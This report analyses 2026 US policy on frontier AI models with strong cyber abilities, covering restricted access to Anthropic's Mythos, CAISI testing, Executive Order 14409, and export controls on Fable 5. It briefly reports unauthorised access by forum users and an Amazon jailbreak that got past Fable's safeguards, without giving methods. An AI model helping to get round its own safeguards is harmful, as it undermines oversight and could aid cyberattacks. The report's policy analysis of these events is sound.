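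CAISI was reportedly testing the model too. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American banks, power plants and other critical services defend themselves, had a briefing from Anthropic but no access. Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA had lost more than a third of its staff under Trump, but could not establish whether that had slowed the agency down. The Treasury and the White House's national cyber director were negotiating access for civilian agencies. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), one administration official said the talks were making progress with the White House but none with the Pentagon. On April 17 Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and both sides called the meeting productive.

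### The White House opposes a wider circle

Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to around 120. On April 29 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed the plan, and an unnamed official confirmed this to Bloomberg (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*).

Officials had two objections. The first was security, because access can leak from each new organisation that receives it. In a recent example, a small group in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restrictions, according to a person and documents that Bloomberg consulted.

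The second objection was that Anthropic might not have enough computing capacity to serve 70 more customers without slowing the model down for the government. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, was among those who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. Anthropic had signed deals for more capacity with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but it would take time to build. The company replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "Compute is not a constraint" and that it was talking to the government about giving others access.

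The two objections are separate, since more computers would not make a leak less dangerous, and a shortage would matter even if all 70 newcomers were trustworthy. The objection about capacity amounts to a claim to priority, because the government wanted to be sure it could use a privately owned model, two months after ordering its agencies to give up the company's products. The reports mention no law that let the White House refuse, and Anthropic did not say whether it would contest the government's authority. In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 organisations, taking the programme past the disputed figure, so the White House at most delayed the expansion.

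### Marketing or rationing

Sceptics suspected that Anthropic had commercial reasons for the restriction. The Star's *Report: White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) mentions accusations that the company was overhyping a technology it sells while competing closely with OpenAI.

UK AISI's results count against the idea that the danger was invented. The institute doesn't sell Anthropic's models and found a clear advance over every other model it had tested. But its results support a narrower claim than Anthropic's announcement, because they concern weakly defended networks and don't cover the thousands of flaws Anthropic reported. OpenAI also soon made a similar advance. By May, UK AISI had found that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" its forecast for cyber skills, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI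 model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The announcement was very good publicity, but it was also substantially true, and publicity alone would not have required Anthropic to turn away paying customers.

The rationing theory is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's promise of $100 million in free use seems to count against a shortage of computers, but it covered a limited amount of work for a few dozen organisations, while a public launch could have brought in millions of users. At the prices Anthropic set for later use, $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, an attempt of the length that UK AISI allowed would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, so the credits would pay for at least 8,000 attempts. Anthropic's denial doesn't settle the matter, because the company was responding to a question about 70 more organisations, not about a general release. It also had good reason to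 deny a shortage to its customers.

Anthropic's choice of partners and its later conduct fit the security explanation better. It gave free use to organisations that maintain widely used software, when it could have rationed a scarce product by raising the price or selling to the highest bidders. In April it said it needed filters for the most dangerous answers before a public release, and Fable 5 had them when it came out in June. But capacity may well have grown over the same two months, which could also explain the timing. Most likely, fear of misuse decided who got Mythos Preview, and limited capacity meant that Anthropic lost less by waiting.

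### How much time the delay bought

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones at about four months. UK AISI estimates four to seven months for cyber tasks. If the lag is counted from April 7, a model as capable as Mythos Preview should become available for anyone in the world to download between August 7 and November 7.

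Defenders gain more from those months the faster they work. Suppose the model has found 1,000 flaws, and maintainers repair half of the remaining ones in each period of a given length. The table shows how many are still unrepaired when attackers catch up. If Anthropic had released the model without filters on the first day, attackers could have started looking for all 1,000 right away.

| Time needed to repair half the flaws | Still open after 4 months | Still open after 7 months |
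|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 250 | 88 |
| 6 months | 630 | 445 |

These repair speeds are invented, but they show how seven months of slow repairs can leave more security holes than four months of fast ones. Repairs also protect only those who install them, which is why UK AISI's first advice to organisations was to apply security updates regularly.

The true head start could have been longer or shorter than the lag. Some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before April 7. Developers of open models also couldn't distil a model they had no access to, whereas past lags were mostly measured using models on public sale. Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model of July 2026, was still far behind on cyber tasks more than three months after the announcement. But OpenAI had a comparable model by May, and an attacker who could get round its safeguards, or steal access as the forum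 users did, would not have had to wait for an open model. Against such attackers, the delay gave defenders perhaps a month or two.

### Three more testing agreements

In Washington, Mythos Preview revived the idea of testing models before launch. In early May, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering federal reviews of the most capable models, possibly without the power to stop a release. *Trump Eyes Federal Reviews for Advanced AI Models Before Launch* (Ticong, 2026) relays that officials discussed giving roles to the NSA, the national cyber director and the Director of National Intelligence, and perhaps bringing back CAISI, which the administration had sidelined.

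On May 5 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI would evaluate models before and after release, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, with experts from across the government.

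CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. Its announcement did not name those models or give results, so officials knew of capable models that the public had never heard of. The testing remained voluntary, and *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted that the government did not disclose the terms of the agreements.

### The order Trump did not sign

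An executive order was meant to give the arrangement a firmer basis. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) described a leaked draft. Most of it concerned the government's own defences, including a Treasury-led clearing house for finding and patching software flaws. One section would have let a developer ask whether its new model was a "covered frontier model", based on a threshold the NSA would set through classified tests. The developer could then give the government and selected "trusted partners" access before the public launch. The draft expressly ruled out any compulsory licence or clearance.

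The White House briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and other companies on the plan on May 19. Under the plan, they could share a model up to 90 days before launch, according to a report relayed by Srivastava (2026) in *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review*. Trump was to sign the order on May 21, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already on their way.

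Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the AI executive order. He said the United States was ahead of China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Some of the sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said the signing was postponed because several chief executives couldn't attend. That might explain the change of date, but not Trump's complaints about the text.

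Sacks had phoned Trump that morning and, in one official's words, "derailed" the order. He reportedly passed on the industry's worry that voluntary review would become a licensing system and let China catch up. Fortune (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also played a key role in the lobbying. SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026) cited a Politico report that Elon Musk also opposed the order and that OpenAI supported it. Musk's xAI had agreed to CAISI's tests only 16 days earlier, so if the report is right, he seems to have objected more to a formal federal framework than to testing itself.

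The worry about China was partly justified. If open-weight models are four months behind, a company that used the full 90 days would lose about three quarters of its lead before launch. But it could still use the model internally and train the next one during that time, so the delay would hurt its sales and foreign adoption more than its technical progress. The draft also didn't require any company to wait. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the drawbacks were acceptable, though they conceded that a secret NSA threshold and a say in choosing "trusted partners" would let officials favor some companies over others.

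They argued that without an order the government would still get its way, but through private channels and on different terms each time. The White House had just done this with Anthropic's 70 organisations, and the public knew of its objection only from unnamed officials. On June 2, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, the White House released a version of the order as Executive Order 14409.

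## June 2026: classified benchmarks and the end of published federal evaluations

Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA a central role in deciding which AI models the US government treats as powerful hacking tools. A week after President Trump signed it, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI, the civilian testing unit, to stop publishing its assessments.

Much of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defence. It gave federal agencies 30 days to start strengthening their own systems and the Treasury the same time to form the leaked draft's clearing house for software flaws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for the clearing house in its 2027 budget. Section 3 of the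 order covers the release of new models.

### The benchmark and the label

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order contains neither the threshold nor a description of the tests. It applies only to cyber abilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model "covered".

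The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. This wording could mean that the director only sets the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to mean that the director also decides whether each model crosses it. Hickok is probably right, because someone has to apply the threshold and the order assigns the job to no one else.

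Officials share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its own model scored. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right that designation doesn't depend on the developer's consent. But without the developer's help, the NSA would probably have to wait for a closed model's launch to test it, because nobody outside the company can use it before then. The order attaches no duty or penalty to the label, though customers and other officials may treat a designated model differently.

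Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the president gave up nothing, since he would have needed a law to create such a requirement and the order relies on none. The disclaimer also limits only what officials can do under Section 3, while another clause preserves the powers agencies already have. Later in June, before the voluntary framework existed, the Commerce Department made Anthropic disable two models for foreign users.

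### Thirty days before release to partners

The framework lets a developer give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", a group of selected organisations. The order sets no date for release to anyone else. Much of the press coverage misreported the 30 days as a period before public release. Breaking Defense wrote of 30 days "prior to publication", and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* wrote of 30 days before a model's "wider release".

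Anthropic announced partner access to Mythos on April 7 and released a filtered public model, Fable 5, in the second week of June. If the framework had applied and the government had used its full 30 days, officials would have had Mythos from March 8, about three months before the public got a version of it.

The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, but the order contains no selection criteria. Just Security points out that the partner stage also has no end date, so a model could remain available only to partners indefinitely. That would require the developer's cooperation, and most developers want to sell their models widely. Large companies might still accept long restrictions in return for government protection from smaller competitors. The law firm A&O Shearman soon urged companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves to be chosen as partners.

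David Sacks, who had helped to stop the earlier draft, called the cut from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their launches. This is plausible if a company spends a month on final checks anyway, but a long partner stage could still delay the public launch. The text also works poorly for a company that releases a model to everyone at once, because the 30 days are counted back from a partner release that would never happen.

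### The instruction to CAISI

The order doesn't mention CAISI. It only requires the agencies in charge to consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI.

The Journal reported on June 9 that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented the order. The report, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working together, but in her quoted statement she neither confirmed nor explained the instruction.

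The order does not require the halt. Section 3 classifies a new benchmarking process but does not apply to CAISI's existing reports. A short pause would make sense while agencies agreed on what to keep secret. But the Journal also described a dispute over responsibilities. Some officials believed that the order gave CAISI's work to a new group and that Cairncross wanted more control over testing. Gizmodo linked the instruction to growing concern about cyberattacks and biological weapons. These explanations could all be true, but no official has confirmed any of them on the record.

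CAISI kept testing models internally, so the government could still use its results, but the unit was losing standing in other ways. According to the Journal, White House officials had already made it take down its May announcement of new testing agreements. A June 5 presidential memorandum on AI and national security did not mention CAISI in a section on AI threats. That week, OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, called for the unit to have more resources and responsibilities.

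Some accounts exaggerated how much CAISI had published. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) credited it with "a public track record of more than forty evaluations". The figure comes from the May announcement, in which NIST wrote only that CAISI had "completed" that many. Far fewer reports are known to be public. They include CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. The second put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026). Under its old name, the unit had also published the 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 with its British counterpart. CAISI probably never published most of its more than 40 evaluations, and it was publishing only occasionally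 before the halt.

### Senator Budd's case for publishing

On June 26 the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the effort to secure government systems, called the NSA's expertise critical, and wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together.

Budd argued for publication largely because of competition with China. CAISI had published comparisons of Chinese and American models, and its reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped businesses avoid them. He also thought published research helped American companies and independent testers improve their own evaluations.

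The first argument is much stronger for Chinese models than for American ones, because publishing a weakness in a DeepSeek model may drive customers away from DeepSeek, while publishing one in an OpenAI model may help DeepSeek. A government that thought only about competition would publish the weaknesses of Chinese models and hide those of American ones. Budd's argument about research applies equally to both, though his request left officials to decide how much they could publish.

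A later Just Security article gives another reason to publish results on Chinese models. If Washington bans a model without showing its evidence, businesses and allied governments may see the ban as arbitrary.

### A partial return to publication

CAISI published again on July 17, three weeks after Budd's letter, releasing an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (CAISI, 2026). Six days later, it and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. There is no evidence that Budd's letter prompted either assessment.

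The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), also includes results for named American models, which CAISI tested with their outer filters switched off. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. CTF-Archive is a set of hacking puzzles, and PortBench is a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language.

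| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive | PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% | 78.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% | 80.1% |

The text of UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) refers to the American models only as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". On average, these took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. But Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in one of its ten attempts. In April only Mythos Preview had done this, and it is useful for defenders to know that by the end of July anyone could download a model that sometimes could.

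CAISI also published less about Chinese models than before. On August 13 Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on censorship and propaganda in these models, although the AI Action Plan had called for such reports. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on either. Khanna asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, why officials had blocked CAISI's reports.

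*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News on November 8, stated that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". That can't be true of the whole period since June, because CAISI updated the Kimi K3 assessment on August 12, but it may well be true of the months after that. By November the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre had been without a permanent director since July, and its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

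According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration was also planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Cairncross had reportedly helped to stop the centre's publications.

This history fits poorly with the reported reason for the halt. If CAISI had only been waiting for the administration to implement the order, it should have published nothing in July and resumed after August, when the White House finalised its testing framework but did not publish it. Instead, CAISI published two reports on Chinese models in July and had apparently stopped publishing by November. Competition with China may explain those two reports. A more ordinary explanation is that CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model and write about it freely, while American companies may attach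 confidentiality terms to their unreleased models. The lack of a permanent director could account for some of the later silence.

### What should stay secret

Hickok opposes the order's secrecy but acknowledges the main argument for it, which is that a public benchmark would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Published results can also show attackers which models to use. For example, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2, which is free to download, never refused to help in ten tests of developing attacks. Classified tests could also use unpatched software flaws, and a secret threshold makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to score just below it.

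These are good reasons to protect test questions and detailed findings, but weaker ones for hiding scores. CAISI keeps PortBench's tasks private and still publishes the results. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. Without revealing the questions, CAISI reported that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Six weeks after the order, CAISI also published Mythos Preview's score for developing attacks, which suggests that officials didn't consider every such score dangerous.

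Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, so a small change in method can noticeably change a result. The two July reports give different ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2, 21.4% in the first and 24% in the second, although the first gives a margin of only 0.9 points. Anyone can see this discrepancy, and other researchers can rerun the test because ExploitBench is public, whereas only people with access to a classified benchmark could check its results this way.

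A developer that disagrees with the NSA would also struggle to contest its designation. It may not see the test, and the order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. Hickok adds that outsiders can't tell whether the NSA treats all companies alike, and that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress. This is a particular problem for Anthropic. The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, which had blacklisted the company that spring, so even a correct designation of an Anthropic model could look like retaliation.

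Without published results, a hospital or a foreign government choosing a model has to rely on the developer's claims or on private evaluators, who may have less access. Hickok doubts that many foreign governments would accept the NSA's word instead. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems could become a target for attackers if they hold sensitive details about models.

The NSA could keep its tasks classified and still publish the threshold and each released model's score. Outsiders could not rerun the tests, but they could see whether the government had designated one company's model and not a rival's that scored higher.

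## June–July 2026: Washington withdraws one model and limits another

Ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which included a disclaimer about mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two AI models. Two weeks later, without a public order, the White House persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of a third model.

### From launch to shutdown in three days

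Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, a successor to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong filters on cybersecurity requests, while Mythos 5, which had fewer filters, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. It said none had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

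Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past one of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to an Axios report cited in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026). At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

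Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reported that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

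The two sides disagree about that afternoon. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). A source in the Axios report said that officials cited a national-security threat without giving details, and that Anthropic immediately asked what the threat was. Both accounts may be partly true, since Anthropic could have asked for details and still declined to withdraw the model within 90 minutes.

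On June 14 more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. The next day Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and the two sides kept talking almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

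### When using a model counts as an export

American export law covers technical information as well as goods. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if a company in California shows a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer on its staff, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule exempts American citizens and permanent residents.

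The Commerce Department normally adds items to its control list by issuing a rule. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on that company, as it had done to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that provision. The second is a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

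The department had a reasonable case for controlling the weights, since an employee who can copy them has the technology itself. But Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control might keep some of Anthropic's researchers from fixing the fault that worried the government. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted the company's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restriction.

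Ordinary users are a harder case because they never receive the weights or code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had concluded that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The department might reply that foreign rivals can use a model's answers for distillation, so access is in effect a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive. A skilled programmer can likewise reconstruct source code from a program's machine-readable version, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. The department also wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

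Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote before the letter became public, suggested another argument, that some answers could themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use tools for cyberattacks. This avoids the problem of remote access, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular kinds of answer. It also applied to every foreign person in the world, although the military-intelligence regulation concerns specific countries. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face. That seems right for the weights, but the order's legal basis was weak when applied to a Canadian office worker asking Fable 5 to summarise a contract.

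Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court without a live dispute to decide.

### Lutnick's reasons and Anthropic's objection

According to Reuters, Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. The reports are compatible because Lutnick named a danger but didn't explain why these two models created it.

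Anthropic replied on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the report it believed to be behind the order showed the model identifying a few minor, previously known flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on June 30, disclosed that Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw in one case. It also reported that many less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese intelligence officers would not have denied them anything that Amazon's researchers had found.

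But Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, and they cover only what was in one report. Officials who had just learned of a gap in the safeguards could not know what a more persistent attacker would get through it. Anthropic responds that it sets its filters to block many harmless requests as a margin of safety, and that the technique only got through requests within that margin. It added that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI was reportedly under instructions not to publish its assessments at the time, so the public learned of its verdict from Anthropic.

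Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the order before a House committee in July. He told members that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. If CAISI did advise against Fable 5 before June 12, it must have changed its mind within 18 days or disagreed with whoever approved the launch. Lutnick's June 30 announcement hints at disagreement between agencies. He wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and "ensure alignment across the US Government", as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

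The Amazon finding also doesn't explain the order against Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Semafor reported a separate American worry that some of these partners were too close to China. The partner in question was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. This fits the concern about diversion in the letter and the decision to let Mythos 5 return to American organisations first. However, officials could have addressed it by removing that partner, without acting against Fable 5.

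Hostility towards Anthropic is another possible motive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. But Hegseth's department did not issue the order, so his approval is poor evidence of Lutnick's reasons.

### The terms of the return

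Lutnick's letter of June 26 lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 only for organisations on an attached list and for their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

The letter of June 30 removed the licence requirement for both models and recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for both models and future ones, as The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to a Reuters story relayed in Ukrainian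 by LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026). Officials thus gained some say over the company's later releases, though how much is uncertain.

Anthropic published its own list of commitments. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it would give the government expanded early access to both the model and its safeguards. Company engineers would work beside the testers. Anthropic would also report serious jailbreaks quickly, show officials its intelligence on attackers before publishing it, and set aside computing capacity for government research. It said some of this continued existing work.

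Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more of its customers' harmless requests during ordinary programming. If older models really could find the same flaws, the filter inconvenienced programmers more than it hindered attackers.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would measure how much a technique adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first two. A shared scale might have narrowed the disagreement in June, but a company that rates jailbreaks of its own product has an interest in low scores.

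### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

While Anthropic was negotiating, the White House offices of the national cyber director and of science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on June 24 and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

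Altman told his staff the next day that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to a memo quoted by Gold in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. He wrote that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. OpenAI began the limited preview on June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. The company said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it was acting at the government's request and planned a general release "in the coming weeks". It also wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI accepted the limit as the best route to wider availability and wanted a "repeatable process" for later models. The public launch followed on July 9.

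| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Licence requirement with criminal and civil penalties | Request, with no known legal order |
| Notice | 90 minutes, three days after launch | Before launch, in talks that began before June 12 |
| Evidence shown | Verbal account to the company; no published findings | Officials previewed the model; no published findings |
| Delay | 14 days for Mythos 5 at approved US institutions, 18 days until officials lifted all controls | 13 days from limited preview to public launch |

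The delays were similar, but Anthropic's customers lost a product they were already using, while OpenAI's customers only had to wait. Legion told the court that the loss was eroding its viability as a business. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find every internal tool that might send requests to the two models, because a foreign employee could be using one of the models without knowing it. However, the arrangement with OpenAI involved officials in choosing individual customers from the start, whereas Lutnick's first letter did not.

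It is also hard to judge how freely OpenAI consented. The company had been working with the administration on the launch since before the order against Anthropic, so fear of a similar order can't fully explain its cooperation. But by the time of the request, it had seen what might happen if it refused. Kessler made the connection explicit in July when he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was answering a question about companies that might not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

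The request to OpenAI weakens the theory that the government simply wanted to punish Anthropic. According to Gold's source, both OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos, and officials restricted it too. They used a gentler method, but nobody had started using the model yet.

### Who should be able to withdraw a model

Anthropic accepted that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, with a third-party assessment before its use and protection against political favouritism. But the company objected to an order without written evidence or a defined procedure. It also warned that if any narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

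Rozenshtein similarly argued that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to decide when and by what process. The Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated June 18, also questions the new use of export law. Legislation would be slow, but without it a company cannot know which faults could lead the government to take its model off the market.

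Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology-policy organisation, made the most detailed proposal. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes stricter remedies for greater dangers. A narrow jailbreak would require a fix and monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to people misusing it, the developer would have to limit access and keep better logs. A dangerous capability with weak safeguards would lead to temporary restrictions, and only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order.

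A new agency would apply this scale. It would check an urgent claim within 72 hours, could then order a temporary remedy, and would have to issue a written finding within 30 days. Rasser would also require unclassified findings to guard against industry and political influence. An order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline. Rasser thinks 72 hours is enough because the agency would be testing one specific claim about a model it had already examined.

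Under Rasser's scale, Fable 5 would have kept running in June if Anthropic's description of the jailbreak was right. But Sacks said the same finding made a "cyber weapon" operable, which would put the jailbreak at or near the top of the scale. The outcome therefore depends on an assessor both sides trust, and Rasser concedes that CAISI is currently too exposed to politics to be that assessor. CAISI had about 30 staff, and he cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year.

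Rasser also wants a compulsory 30-day review before each frontier release. He argues that it would mostly overlap with tests companies already run, and that a predictable delay is less disruptive than a sudden shutdown. The June case is weak evidence for this part of the plan, because Amazon's researchers found a gap in Fable 5 within days of its launch even though government testers had already examined it and, by one account, officials had approved it. The emergency procedure is much better suited to problems found after release.

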